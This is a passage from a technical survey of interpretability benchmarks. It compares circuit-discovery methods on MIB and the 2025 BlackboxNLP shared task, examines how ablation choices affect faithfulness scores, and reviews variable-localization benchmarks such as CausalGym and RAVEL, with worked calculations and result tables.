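$$\mathrm{CPR}=0.4\cdot\tfrac{0.2+0.9}{2}+0.5\cdot\tfrac{0.9+1.0}{2}=0.695,\qquad \mathrm{CMD}=0.4\cdot\tfrac{0.8+0.1}{2}+0.5\cdot\tfrac{0.1+0}{2}=0.205$$

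Now suppose that another method has faithfulness 0.2, 1.4 and 1.0, because its middle circuit leaves out components that hurt the answer:

$$\mathrm{CPR}=0.4\cdot\tfrac{0.2+1.4}{2}+0.5\cdot\tfrac{1.4+1.0}{2}=0.92,\qquad \mathrm{CMD}=0.4\cdot\tfrac{0.8+0.4}{2}+0.5\cdot\tfrac{0.4+0}{2}=0.34$$

The second method scores better than the first on CPR but worse on CMD. The two metrics can disagree like this only if a circuit's faithfulness rises above 1. Otherwise, the two areas always add up to the width of the range (0.695 + 0.205 = 0.9), so a better CPR means a better CMD. In practice, MIB also uses different circuits for the two metrics. For CPR it picks the connections with the highest scores, and for CMD those with the largest absolute scores, which can include harmful connections.

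The areas give little weight to small circuits, although most researchers want small circuits. Half of the width covers circuits with 50% to 100% of the connections, and less than a hundredth covers circuits with up to 1%. If a method's circuits recovered nothing with up to 1% of the connections and everything with 2% or more, its CMD would be about 0.014, as good as the best scores in the benchmark.

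### What the standard methods scored

For the planted circuit, MIB reports the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen true connection gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. For the natural models, the table gives the range of CMD on the public test sets.

| Method | AUROC on the planted circuit (higher is better) | CMD on natural models (lower is better) | Model–task pairs tested |
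|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.68–0.75 | 11 |
| Exact patching of connections | 0.28 | 0.02–0.49 | 3 |
| Plain attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.01–0.18 | 11 |
| Refined version, steps between inputs | 0.71 | 0.00–0.22 | 11 |
| Refined version, steps at each layer | 0.81 | 0.00–0.37 | 11 |
| Plain attribution, whole nodes | 0.30 | 0.28–0.69 | 11 |
| Refined attribution, whole nodes | 0.62 | 0.18–0.67 | 11 |
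| Learned mask | 0.74 | 0.03–0.20 | 3 |
| Information flow routes (no interventions) | 0.71 | 0.22–0.83 | 11 |

The random scores show that a random half of a model's connections does almost none of the task. A method would have a CMD of 0.75 if its circuits recovered nothing until they held more than half of the network and then improved steadily to 1. The three attribution methods that score connections each got a CMD below 0.1 on 8 of the 11 pairs, too far below the random scores for noise to plausibly explain. The refined version that takes its gradients at steps between the two inputs did best on average across CMD and CPR.

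Node-level methods, which score components instead of connections, do worse on CMD. Mueller and colleagues attribute this to the fact that including one component counts all its outgoing connections toward the circuit's size. The CPR results are less uniform. On multiple-choice questions in Llama, refined node-level attribution reached 1.87, compared with 1.05 for the refined method that did best overall, and it also came first in Gemma.

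Exact patching measures the effect that attribution patching only estimates, yet its results were surprisingly uneven. For indirect object identification in GPT-2, it had the best CPR (2.30) and the best CMD (0.02). But in Qwen its CMD on the same task was 0.49, and on the planted circuit its AUROC of 0.28 was below that of random scores. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons. Exact patching is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, and it tests connections one at a time. The first reason doesn't fully account for the planted circuit. Fewer examples would make the scores noisier, which should pull the AUROC towards 0.5, but 0.28 means that the true connections tended to rank low. The second can't be a full explanation either, because attribution patching has the same limitation and did much better.

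A method's score also depends on how it ablates connections during its search. On indirect object identification in GPT-2, plain attribution patching did better with counterfactual values (a CMD of 0.03) than with averages (0.29). Mueller and colleagues expected this, because the test also uses counterfactual values. On the planted circuit, where the answer key is a list of connections, averages did slightly better (0.78 against 0.73). Part of the advantage of counterfactual values on natural models therefore probably comes from searching under the same conditions as the test.

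### The 2025 shared task

The BlackboxNLP workshop on interpreting language models used MIB for an open competition in 2025. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that three teams entered eight methods in the circuit track. They found no clear winner, because the best method depended on which score was used, and they left the leaderboard open for new entries.

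Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, averaged the connection scores of the three attribution methods with those of a learned pruning mask, which they had initialized with attribution scores. On the private test set, this ensemble raised the average CPR over three model–task pairs from 1.59 to 1.83, while the average CMD stayed at 0.03. About three quarters of the gain came from one pair, indirect object identification in GPT-2, where CPR rose from 1.89 to 2.43. Exact patching had already reached 2.39 on that pair, so the ensemble may mostly be a way to get the same result with less computation in a small model.

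Another team worked on the step from scores to circuits. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, noticed that a connection's attribution score can be positive on one sample of the data and negative on another. Across ten samples, this happened to 9.1% of the connections with non-negligible scores for indirect object identification in GPT-2, and to 6.5% for multiple-choice questions in Qwen. Since the sign is supposed to show whether a connection helps or harms, they remove connections whose sign is uncertain. The filter draws τ new datasets from the original by sampling with replacement, each as large as the original, and scores every connection on each of them. For a connection *e* with mean score μ<sub>e</sub> and standard deviation σ<sub>e</sub>, it then computes the interval

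$$\mu_e\pm z\cdot\frac{\sigma_e}{\sqrt{\tau}}$$

with *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence. The connection stays only if the whole interval lies beyond a threshold on the positive or the negative side, and μ<sub>e</sub> becomes its score.

This interval is too narrow. Each resampled dataset is full-sized, so σ<sub>e</sub> already estimates the uncertainty of the score. Dividing by √τ gives the uncertainty of the average over resamples, which shrinks as more resamples are drawn, even without new data. For example, a connection with a mean of 0.010 and a standard deviation of 0.012 over ten resamples gets an interval of 0.010 ± 0.007. With a threshold of zero, the filter keeps this connection, although the ordinary bootstrap interval, 0.010 ± 0.024, includes zero. The filter therefore removes only the least stable connections.

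It still had a clear effect on the validation data:

| Model and task | CPR without filter | CPR with filter | CMD without filter | CMD with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect object | 2.93 | 3.19 | 0.041 | 0.097 |
| Qwen-2.5, indirect object | 2.26 | 2.62 | 0.025 | 0.285 |
| Gemma-2, indirect object | 5.44 | 5.61 | 0.056 | 0.035 |
| Qwen-2.5, multiple choice | 1.24 | 1.25 | 0.140 | 0.326 |
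| Gemma-2, multiple choice | 1.82 | 1.91 | 0.123 | 0.091 |
| Gemma-2, easy science | 1.92 | 1.98 | 0.042 | 0.049 |

CPR rose every time, but CMD got worse in four of the six cases, once by a factor of eleven. Nikankin and colleagues therefore used other techniques for CMD. They reserved a share of each circuit for connections with positive scores, and replaced the usual greedy selection, which adds one connection at a time, with an integer program that picks the best-scoring connected set as a whole. On the public test data, this lowered CMD in four of six cases, by less than 0.003 each time, and raised it in the other two. The integer program found sets with much higher total scores than greedy selection did, but this barely improved faithfulness, which suggests that the scores don't predict well what a set of connections does together. Arad and colleagues suggest that removing inconsistent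 connections may have made this team's circuits behave more like the full model, but most of the figures in the table indicate the opposite.

The third team scored entire paths from input to output. Arad and colleagues report that this method's CMD for indirect object identification was 0.02 in GPT-2 and 0.57 in Qwen.

Most of these improvements are small compared with differences unrelated to the new ideas. The baseline rows in the organisers' results repeat the figures that Mueller and colleagues published for the public test set, while the entries' scores come from the private one. Compared with the private baselines for indirect object identification, Nikankin and colleagues' entry had a real gain in CPR only in Llama (2.39 against a baseline of 2.04). Its scores were 1.89 against 1.89 in GPT-2, 1.71 against 1.73 in Qwen and 3.01 against 3.03 in Gemma. Implementation details matter even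 more. In Gemma, Nikankin and colleagues' own baseline had a CPR of 5.62 on the public test set, while the highest MIB figure for the same family of methods is 3.20. Mondorf and colleagues also say they could not exactly reproduce MIB's baselines.

### The same circuit under another ablation

MIB makes methods comparable by fixing one way to ablate the rest of the network. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, had shown how much depends on that decision. They list six choices that a researcher has to make:

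- how finely to divide the network
- whether to replace a component's whole output, one connection or one complete path
- what value to put in
- at which tokens to do it
- whether to destroy the base input's signal or restore it in a run on the counterfactual
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else

Seven earlier studies had used seven different combinations.

Kevin Wang and colleagues reported that their indirect object circuit recovered 87% of GPT-2's preference for the correct name. In their test, they replaced whole components with their average values, but only at the tokens where the circuit did not use them. Miller and colleagues tested the same circuit in other ways, and some reasonable versions of the test gave scores above 100% or below 0%. The version that replaced connections instead of components matches the original claim most closely, because that claim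 was about connections, but its median score was well over 100%.

The score even depends on whether the averaging is done before or after taking percentages. Suppose the full model scores the right name above the wrong one by 4 on one sentence and by 1 on another, and the circuit does so by 3 and 1.5. Averaging first gives 2.25/2.5, or 90%. Taking the percentage for each sentence first gives 75% and 150%, which average 112.5%. On the real data, the second calculation also gave substantially higher figures. Despite its good average, the circuit matched the full model poorly on many individual sentences. The middle half of the sentence scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers were in the tens of thousands of percent.

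Even when a program's workings are known, which connections count as part of its circuit can depend on the ablation. Miller and colleagues showed this with the compiled Tracr program that computes the fraction of tokens that are the letter x. One of its connections carries only information about token positions, which are the same for every input. Setting that connection to zero breaks the program, which suggests it belongs to the circuit, but copying in its value from another input changes nothing because the value is the same. Earlier researchers had included the connection in the answer key, so three methods that search by copying values from other inputs all appeared to make mistakes. When the answer key was based on the same kind of ablation as the search, all three scored perfectly.

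Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of inputs doesn't define a best circuit until the ablation is also chosen. That choice partly determines what is being tested. Replacing activations with zeros tests for everything the model needs, including the parts that recognise that a name should come next. Replacing them with averages over similar sentences leaves those parts working and tests only how the model picks the name. The search for circuits is just as sensitive to such settings as the test is. By varying several of them at once, *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) obtained many different circuits for this one task in GPT-2 small.

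### Can a worse circuit get a higher score?

A benchmark could still be useful if its scores changed with the ablation, as long as better circuits still scored higher. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (October 2026) tested this condition in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* by comparing pairs of circuits of exactly the same size. On 100 prompts, they measured each circuit's faithfulness as the closeness of its output probabilities to the full model's, using KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. On 100 other prompts, they measured how often the circuit gave the same answer as the full model or, for one task that asks for a later year, how often it gave a valid answer. This second test always filled in the rest of the network with values from other prompts, which is called resampling. They counted a pair as misranked if the circuit with higher faithfulness did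 worse on the second test.

The pairs came from ten InterpBench models and from four tasks with circuits that researchers had already found by hand, three of them in GPT-2 small and one in a four-layer model. To keep search methods out of the picture, Geng and colleagues first made variants of the known circuits by swapping some of their connections for others. When the faithfulness score also used resampling, it misranked 4.4% to 7.8% of pairs of variants on the four hand-studied tasks, and 0.7% to 16.3% on the InterpBench models. They then ran four discovery methods 30 times per task and compared the circuits that each had found:

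| Discovery method (hand-studied tasks) | Misranked, resampling | Average loss, in percentage points | Misranked, averages | Misranked, zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain attribution patching | 15.9% | 1.8 | 23.1% | 44.1% |
| Refined attribution patching | 24.4% | 1.1 | 46.2% | 37.6% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.9 | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| Learned mask | 13.2% | 2.0 | 18.8% | 42.9% |

The loss is how much less often the wrongly preferred circuit gave the right answer on the second test, when both tests used resampling.

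Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to what they call context distortion. Ablating the rest of the network changes the signals that a circuit's components normally receive from it, and a circuit may score well because it happens to tolerate the replacements. To test this, they took 100 pairs of circuits that were misranked on both sets of prompts and restored some of the full model's original signals in both circuits. In 96 cases they found a set of signals that corrected the ranking on both sets of prompts, and in 60 restoring the signals entering about 5% of the eligible components was enough. This shows that the ranking can depend on a few replaced signals. But the search tried up to 50 sets per pair, so the figure of 96 is hard to judge without knowing how often the same search overturns a correct ranking.

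Under resampling, the faithfulness score usually ranks pairs correctly, whereas choosing at random would misrank at most half of them. When the score is wrong, the loss is mostly small. Among the edited variants of hand-found circuits, half of the misranked pairs differed by no more than one prompt in a hundred, and only 333 of 2,879 differed by five or more in a hundred. Some of these misrankings are probably sampling noise, and others arise because matching probabilities and matching answers are different goals.

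The losses are much larger when the score uses zero ablation. On one InterpBench model, a variant outscored the planted circuit in 72% of comparisons, even though it agreed with the full model 61 percentage points less often on average. But the second test always used resampling, so its disagreement with a score based on zeros partly reflects the dependence on ablation that Miller and colleagues had already described. Geng and colleagues also acknowledge that their second test measures behaviour. A circuit could give all the model's answers without being the mechanism the model uses.

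### Which comparisons hold up

These objections matter least for the large differences in MIB. MIB tests every method with the same ablation, and a gap between 0.04 and 0.70 is much larger than the near-ties that make up most of the reversals Geng and colleagues found under resampling. The objections matter more for CMD differences of 0.01 or 0.02, like those between the leading entries in the shared task. The ranking also may not hold under other ablations, as the contrast between averages and counterfactual values on the planted circuit suggests.

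Reporting several scores for each circuit helps more when the scores use different ablations than when they only use different formulas. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, designed their software to report six diagnostics for each circuit because changing the ablation can reverse the ranking of methods. Geng and colleagues also computed scores from differences in logits and in probabilities, and in 1,354 comparisons of discovered circuits on the hand-studied tasks, all three scores ranked the worse circuit higher. The scores came from the same ablated runs, so they shared any distortion the ablation had caused. A method that scores best under ablation with both counterfactual values and averages therefore has stronger support than one that scores best on three formulas under only one of those ablations.

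Going back to measuring overlap with a circuit found by hand would not solve the problem. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna et al., 2024) introduced the refined version of attribution patching and compared it with the plain one. Both found circuits that shared most of their components with the reference circuits, but the refined version's circuits were more faithful.

Making the trade-off between size and performance the only goal is also risky, because an optimiser can exploit it. *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a LessWrong post from the Anthropic Fellows Program, describes a test with a nonsense task that the model had no reason to have learned: continuing a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Training a pruning mask still produced a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy. The real task of choosing "he"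 or "she" took only about 10 nodes, but the test shows that a small, accurate circuit isn't proof that the model uses it. The mask in this test was trained to do well on the task itself, whereas MIB's is trained to reproduce the full model's output, which should make such misleading circuits less likely but doesn't rule them out.

CPR and CMD also don't measure whether a circuit is complete. If either of two components is enough to do the same job, a circuit with just one of them can have a faithfulness of 1. Some researchers test for completeness by removing the circuit and checking whether the rest of the model still works. But Mueller and colleagues point out that removing even part of a circuit often breaks the behaviour, so the model's failure is only weak evidence that the circuit is complete. Within MIB, only the AUROC on the planted circuit penalises a method for missing true connections,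 and it comes from one task in one six-layer model.

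## How are methods that locate a variable compared?

A circuit shows which connections a behaviour depends on, but not what information they carry. CausalGym, RAVEL and the second track of MIB compare methods for finding where a network represents a named variable, but they measure success differently.

### Pushing one grammatical feature

*CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) contains 29 tasks based on English grammar, 28 of them adapted from an existing test suite. Each task has pairs of sentence openings that differ in one feature and need different next words. For example, "The author near the senators" continues with "is", and "The authors near the senators" with "are". The feature here is whether the subject is singular or plural, and "senators" is a distractor that stays the same.

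Each feature has only two values, so Arora and colleagues looked for a single direction in the internal state. If **h**<sub>b</sub> and **h**<sub>c</sub> are the states at the same word of the base and counterfactual inputs, and **a** is a direction of length 1, the patch replaces **h**<sub>b</sub> with

$$\mathbf{h}_b+\big((\mathbf{h}_c-\mathbf{h}_b)\cdot\mathbf{a}\big)\,\mathbf{a}$$

This moves the base state along **a** until it matches the counterfactual state in that direction, and leaves the rest of the state unchanged. The methods differ only in how they choose **a**.

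The score is the log odds ratio, which measures how far the patch shifts the model from the base answer *y*<sub>b</sub> towards the counterfactual answer *y*<sub>c</sub>:

$$\log\left(\frac{p(y_b)}{p(y_c)}\cdot\frac{p^*(y_c)}{p^*(y_b)}\right)$$

Here *p* is the probability on the base input without the patch, and *p*\* is the probability with it. Suppose the model gives "is" a probability of 0.6 and "are" 0.1, and the patch changes these to 0.1 and 0.5. The score is log(6 × 5), or about 3.4. A patch with no effect scores 0.

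Arora and colleagues trained each method on 400 pairs per task and tested it on 100 others. They did this for every layer and every part of the sentence, took the best part of the sentence in each layer, and averaged over the layers:

$$\frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{l\in L}\;\max_{r\in R}\;\mathrm{AvgOdds}(l,r)$$

where *L* is the set of layers, *R* the set of sentence parts, and AvgOdds the average log odds ratio over the test pairs. They chose the best part separately for each layer because information moves as the network processes a sentence. One task is about the word "any", which can follow "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed" but not the same sentence with "The athlete". In a model with a billion parameters, the negation had its effect at "that" in the early layers, at "has" in the middle layers and at "landed" in the later ones. Since the information has to be somewhere in the residual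 stream at every layer, a good method should be able to find it in all of them. It can also be spread over several words, though, and then a patch at one word will score badly even if its direction is right.

The models were from the Pythia series, which EleutherAI released in 2023. The table gives the average over all 29 tasks for three of the nine model sizes.

| Method | How it chooses the direction | 14 million parameters | 1 billion | 6.9 billion |
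|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | trains it so that patching gives the counterfactual answer | 3.94 | 10.74 | 9.95 |
| Linear probe | trains it to predict the feature | 1.16 | 3.66 | 3.42 |
| Difference in means | subtracts one class's average state from the other's | 1.04 | 3.17 | 2.91 |
| *k*-means | sorts the states into two clusters without labels | 0.50 | 2.13 | 1.87 |
| PCA | takes the direction of greatest variation | 0.48 | 2.07 | 1.81 |
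| Linear discriminant analysis | rescales the difference in means | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Random direction | – | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

The methods rank in nearly the same order at every size. Linear discriminant analysis rescales the difference in means to make the two classes easier to tell apart, which removes most of its effect on the output. This is another case where a direction that works well for decoding a feature works poorly for changing it.

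DAS leads by a wide margin, but the log odds ratio exaggerates the practical difference. If the odds are 10 to 1 in favour of "is", a patch that makes them 10 to 1 in favour of "are" scores 4.6 and one that makes them 1,000 to 1 scores 9.2, although both flip the answer. DAS is also the only one of the seven methods that uses the model's outputs in training. When Arora and colleagues subtracted each method's score on a control task with arbitrary answers, the probe scored higher than DAS in every model with at least 160 million parameters. Later sections discuss such controls and a re-analysis of these results.

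### Changing one fact and leaving the others

CausalGym doesn't check what else a patch changes. A patch that replaced everything the model represents about the subject could score as well as one that replaced only its grammatical number. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark designed to penalise such broad patches. Suppose the base input is a question about which continent Paris is on, and the counterfactual input is a sentence about Tokyo. If a method has found where the model stores the continent, patching that location should change the answer from Europe to Asia. The same patch should not change the answer to a question about which language people in Paris speak.

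The data cover five types of entity: cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. There are 3,552 cities, each with a country, continent, language, time zone, latitude and longitude. For an attribute *A*, Cause(*A*) is the share of patches that change the answer about *A* to the counterfactual entity's value. Iso(*A*, *A*\*) is the share that leave the answer about another attribute *A*\* unchanged. The Disentangle score gives equal weight to the two goals:

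$$\mathrm{Disentangle}(A)=\frac{1}{2}\left[\mathrm{Cause}(A)+\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|-1}\sum_{A^*\neq A}\mathrm{Iso}(A,A^*)\right]$$

where 𝒜 is the set of all attributes of that type of entity. A patch that does nothing has perfect isolation and no causal effect, so it scores about 50%.

Huang and colleagues tested methods on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, released in 2023, by patching the state at the last token of the entity's name. One test used entities absent from the training data, and the other used new prompts about entities in that data. They reported each method's best layer, whereas Arora and colleagues averaged over layers.

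| Method | Disentangle, new entities (%) | Disentangle, new prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-state patching | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| PCA | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| SAE | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Adversarial linear probe | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Mask on raw dimensions | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| Mask, also trained for isolation | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| DAS, also trained for isolation | 60.1 | 65.6 |

The last method, which Huang and colleagues introduced in the same paper, adds a penalty during training whenever a patch changes the wrong attribute. It scored highest on both tests, as might be expected, since it was trained on both halves of the score. But it beat a patch that does nothing by only 10 to 16 points.

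A Disentangle score of 60% could mean that a patch nearly always changes the target attribute but usually changes the others too, or that it rarely changes any attribute. Huang and colleagues found that patching more dimensions generally raised Cause and lowered Iso.

Some pairs of attributes were hard to separate. Changing a city's country tended to change its language, and changing its latitude tended to change its longitude, though continent and language could be separated. The same pairs were difficult for all five methods that train on labels, despite their different objectives, which suggests that the cause lies in the model. But all five methods look for a flat subspace of a single token's state, so they would miss an attribute that the model stores in a curved region or across several tokens.

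A low Iso score can also be the right result. Country determines continent, so if the model works out a city's continent from its country, a patch that correctly replaces France with Japan will also change Paris's continent to Asia. Huang and colleagues accept that a perfect score may be impossible for some attributes.

### Separating position from letter

In MIB's variable track, researchers submit a featurizer, its inverse, and a rule for choosing which token to apply the featurizer to. The score on most tasks is IIA, computed only on inputs that the model answers correctly. The track also includes part of RAVEL.

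In the multiple-choice tasks, Mueller and colleagues use counterfactual inputs to tell two variables apart, the position of the right answer (first, second, third or fourth) and its letter. Their high-level causal model first finds the position and then looks up the letter there. In an ordinary question, the fourth choice is always D, so a state that holds "fourth" and a state that holds "D" would have the same effect.

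To separate them, Mueller and colleagues change the order of the choices, the letters, or both. Take a base question that states that salmon meat is pink, asks for its colour, and lists A. gray, B. black, C. white, D. pink. The model should answer D. The causal model then makes these predictions:

| Choices in the counterfactual question | Its answer | Prediction if the patch copies the position | Prediction if the patch copies the letter |
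|---|---|---|---|
| A. gray, B. black, C. pink, D. white | C | C | C |
| E. gray, Z. black, F. white, L. pink | L | D | L |
| E. gray, Z. black, F. pink, L. white | F | C | F |

The third question is the most informative. If the patch copies the position, the model should answer C, the third letter of the *base* question. If it copies the letter, the model should answer F, even though F isn't one of the base question's choices. If it copies neither, the answer stays D.

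Mueller and colleagues averaged IIA over the kinds of counterfactual input. In each layer, they tried a few tokens (here the last token and the letter of the correct choice) and kept the best one. They reported both the average over all layers and the best layer's score, which the table gives in parentheses. All scores are in percent. The masks are the desiderata-based masks described earlier.

| Variable and model | DAS | Mask on raw dimensions | Mask on SAE features | Whole state |
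|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter, simple questions, Gemma-2 | 95 (97) | 84 (99) | 73 (90) | 61 (100) |
| Letter, simple questions, Llama-3.1 | 94 (100) | 86 (100) | 80 (99) | 77 (100) |
| Position, simple questions, Gemma-2 | 77 (93) | 63 (84) | 51 (65) | 44 (77) |
| Position, simple questions, Llama-3.1 | 77 (91) | 66 (73) | 58 (65) | 46 (68) |
| Position, science questions, Gemma-2 | 76 (88) | 63 (80) | 54 (70) | 43 (74) |
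| Position, science questions, Llama-3.1 | 74 (84) | 69 (82) | 55 (67) | 47 (72) |
| Carry, Gemma-2 | 31 (35) | 33 (43) | 32 (44) | 29 (35) |
| Carry, Llama-3.1 | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |
| Country of a city, Gemma-2 | 57 (67) | 53 (65) | 49 (56) | 49 (57) |
| Country of a city, Llama-3.1 | 58 (64) | 53 (59) | 50 (57) | 47 (53) |

The best-layer scores are weak evidence of which method is better at finding the letter, because even whole-state patching, which involves no learning, reaches 100% in both models. It presumably does so in a late layer, where the letter is the only thing in the state that matters. The averages are more informative because they include layers where the state also holds other information. But a low average doesn't necessarily mean the method is worse, since the tested tokens may not hold the variable in every layer.

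Position is harder to isolate, and DAS clearly does best on both measures. It reaches 84% to 93% at its best layers, which is good evidence that these models represent the position of the answer separately from its letter.

No method did well on the carry variable. Mueller and colleagues consider the Gemma results to be at chance and see only faint signs of success in Llama. One difference between the two models is that Gemma splits a number into separate digits, while Llama reads it as one token. The models may also have no carry variable, or may represent it in a form that flat subspaces can't capture.

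For indirect object identification in GPT-2, the causal model predicts how strongly the network prefers one name, so methods are scored by squared error, where lower is better. Mueller and colleagues tried to separate the position of the repeated name from its identity within four attention heads. For position, the error was 2.20 with DAS, 2.22 with a mask on raw dimensions, and 2.45 with the best choice of whole heads. For identity, the errors were 2.08, 2.35 and 2.82, in the same order.

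Gaps of one or two points in these tables may not be real. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026), which evaluates a new method under the same protocol, reports that MIB's scores come from single runs. It repeated one of its own experiments on the position variable three times and found a spread of ±0.9 points, about what one test pair contributes to the score. That result covers one method at one site, so it gives only a rough idea of the noise. The 14-point gap between DAS and the raw-dimension mask on position in Gemma is still almost certainly real.

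### What the SAE result means

SAE features did no better than raw dimensions, which is the most discussed finding in the table. Their averages were 6 to 14 points lower on the two multiple-choice tasks and 1 to 4 points lower on the city attributes. In Gemma, however, SAE features were a point ahead at the best layer for continent and for language.

This comparison is fairer than the one in RAVEL because Mueller and colleagues trained the same kind of mask on SAE features and raw dimensions, with the same labels, so the main remaining difference is the coordinates. In RAVEL, Huang and colleagues picked raw dimensions by training a mask on interventions, but picked SAE features with a classifier that predicted the attribute, so the SAE features might have done worse because of how they were chosen.

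SAE features trail by about as much on the science questions, which have 2,251 training examples, as on the simple multiple-choice task, which has only 110. A shortage of training data therefore probably doesn't explain the gap, even though the mask has to choose among far more features when it uses an SAE. Whole-state patching also beat the SAE features at the best layer for position in both models and on both tasks. The mask could select every SAE feature, which should come close to copying the whole state, so either the SAEs fail to reconstruct some of the information about position or the training didn't find the best mask.

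So, for these variables, models and SAEs, translating the state into SAE features first doesn't help a researcher who already knows which variable to change. The SAEs were the public 2024 collections for Gemma and Llama, so SAEs trained differently might do better.

The gap between DAS and the SAE features is harder to interpret because DAS uses the causal model's labels to learn coordinates for the variable under test, whereas an SAE's coordinates are fixed before anyone specifies the variable. Mueller and colleagues therefore treat DAS as an upper reference point for methods that learn features without labels. DAS's lead shows that better coordinates exist, but it would be unreasonable to expect an SAE to find them without labels.

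The result also doesn't show that SAE features are meaningless. People chose all the variables in MIB, and Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that a model's concepts may not correspond to human ones. If a model used several narrower variables where a person sees only "position", an SAE might represent each of them correctly and still score badly. Many researchers use SAEs to suggest variables that nobody has thought of, and a benchmark that supplies the variable in advance can't test this.

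The result also does not show that raw dimensions are easy to understand. IIA is not adjusted for the number of dimensions a mask selects, so a mask that selects a thousand can score the same as one that selects ten. IIA measures control over a variable, so a researcher who wants to understand a model's features needs other evidence.

### Non-linear featurizers in the shared task

Only one team entered the variable track of the 2025 shared task. Arad and colleagues report that it submitted two extensions of DAS. One passes the features through a small neural network, and the other applies only tanh, which compresses large values. The table shows averages over layers, with the best layer in parentheses.

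| Variable and model | DAS | DAS with tanh | DAS with a small network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continent, Llama-3.1 | 75 (83) | 84 (89) | 83 (89) |
| Country, Llama-3.1 | 58 (64) | 70 (79) | 70 (78) |
| Language, Llama-3.1 | 63 (70) | 72 (79) | 72 (79) |
| Position, simple questions, Qwen-2.5 | 78 (100) | 78 (100) | 81 (100) |
| Letter, simple questions, Qwen-2.5 | 86 (95) | 90 (98) | 89 (98) |
| Position, simple questions, Llama-3.1 | 77 (91) | – | 81 (94) |
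| Letter, simple questions, Llama-3.1 | 94 (100) | – | 95 (100) |
| Carry, Llama-3.1 | 54 (65) | 53 (65) | – |

The gains on city attributes are large, and they include country and language, which every label-trained method in RAVEL had struggled to separate. The gains on multiple choice are at most 4 points on average, and results on the carry didn't improve at all. This is some evidence against the idea that the carry is present but needs a non-linear featurizer, although the team tried only the simpler version on it.

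The non-linearity may not have caused the gains. The small network did no better than tanh on the city attributes, so the extra flexibility wasn't needed there. Arad and colleagues also say that the small network was active only in training. If so, the test patches again swapped a flat subspace, and the improvement came from finding a better one. Tuning may also explain part of the difference, because the DAS scores were published by Mueller and colleagues, who had not searched thoroughly for the best settings.

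Arad and colleagues call for more controls before concluding that the new featurizers found variables the model uses. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) argues that a flexible enough featurizer can reach a high IIA for a variable that isn't there. A later section examines this objection.

### What an average hides

An IIA of 75% could mean that the causal model is roughly right everywhere, or exactly right for three quarters of the inputs and wrong for the rest. It could also depend on the mix of test pairs. In MIB's city task, the answer should change for half of the pairs and stay the same for the other half. A featurizer could reach 75% by passing three quarters of each half, or by passing all the pairs that need no change and half of those that do. For this reason, *PLOT* (2026), which proposes another method for locating variables, uses separate test sets for pairs that change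 the variable and pairs that don't, although its main accuracies average over both. RAVEL's Cause and Iso scores make a similar distinction.

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, look for the inputs on which a causal model holds. They call two inputs interchange-consistent if patching from either one into the other gives the output that the causal model predicts, for every variable in it. Their method has four steps:

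1. Keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly.
2. Find a candidate location for the variable, for example with DAS.
3. Test every pair of inputs in both directions and draw a graph in which a line joins each consistent pair. Then search for a large group of inputs in which at least 98% of the pairs are joined. The search starts from each of the ten best-connected inputs and repeatedly adds the input that keeps the group most densely connected.
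4. Train a classifier to predict which new inputs belong to the group.

The causal model holds exactly in a group where every pair is joined. Li and colleagues allow a 2% failure rate because otherwise a few errors would break up a large group.

The fourth step is essential because the search selects inputs whose patches succeeded, which guarantees a high IIA within the group on the data used to find it. Testing on new inputs is the only way to tell whether the group reflects a real boundary.

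Their simplest example is a version of GPT-2 small fine-tuned to compute "(A and B) or C", where each of the three is true half the time. At one site, DAS found a direction for the final answer with an IIA of about 0.78. They explained this score by splitting the inputs according to whether "A and B" was true. The site evidently held C instead of the final answer, and the two are the same whenever "A and B" is false.

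A short calculation supports this. If the patch copies only C, it gives the wrong output when C is false in the counterfactual input and "A and B" differs between the two inputs. The probability of that is

$$\frac{1}{2}\times\left(2\times\frac{1}{4}\times\frac{3}{4}\right)\approx 0.19$$

so the expected IIA is 0.81, close to the observed 0.78. An average that might pass for a noisy version of the right variable was in fact a fairly clean reading of another one.

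Li and colleagues then added "A and B" to the causal model as a separate variable and repeated the procedure at an earlier site, where the inputs split according to A. In this way, they built the causal model step by step, starting with only the final answer. They also concluded that the network computes "(A and B) or C" rather than "(A or C) and (B or C)", although the two formulas give the same answer on every input.

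The second example uses Gemma-2 (2 billion parameters), a language model that wasn't trained for the task. It reads ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and has to answer a question such as who filled the cup. The proposed variable is the relevant statement's position among the ten. Across 512 prompts, only 24% of pairs were consistent, but the successes were concentrated in prompts about the first three statements and the last one, and the failures in prompts about the fourth to the ninth. Chance would not produce such a pattern, because if 24% of pairs passed at random, the largest fully consistent group would have only about eight prompts.

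Earlier researchers had found the same weakness in the middle of the list by checking each position by hand. IIA was 90% on new prompts selected by a classifier that used only position, and 98% on those selected by a classifier that used SAE features. The SAE features evidently contain information beyond position about when the hypothesis holds.

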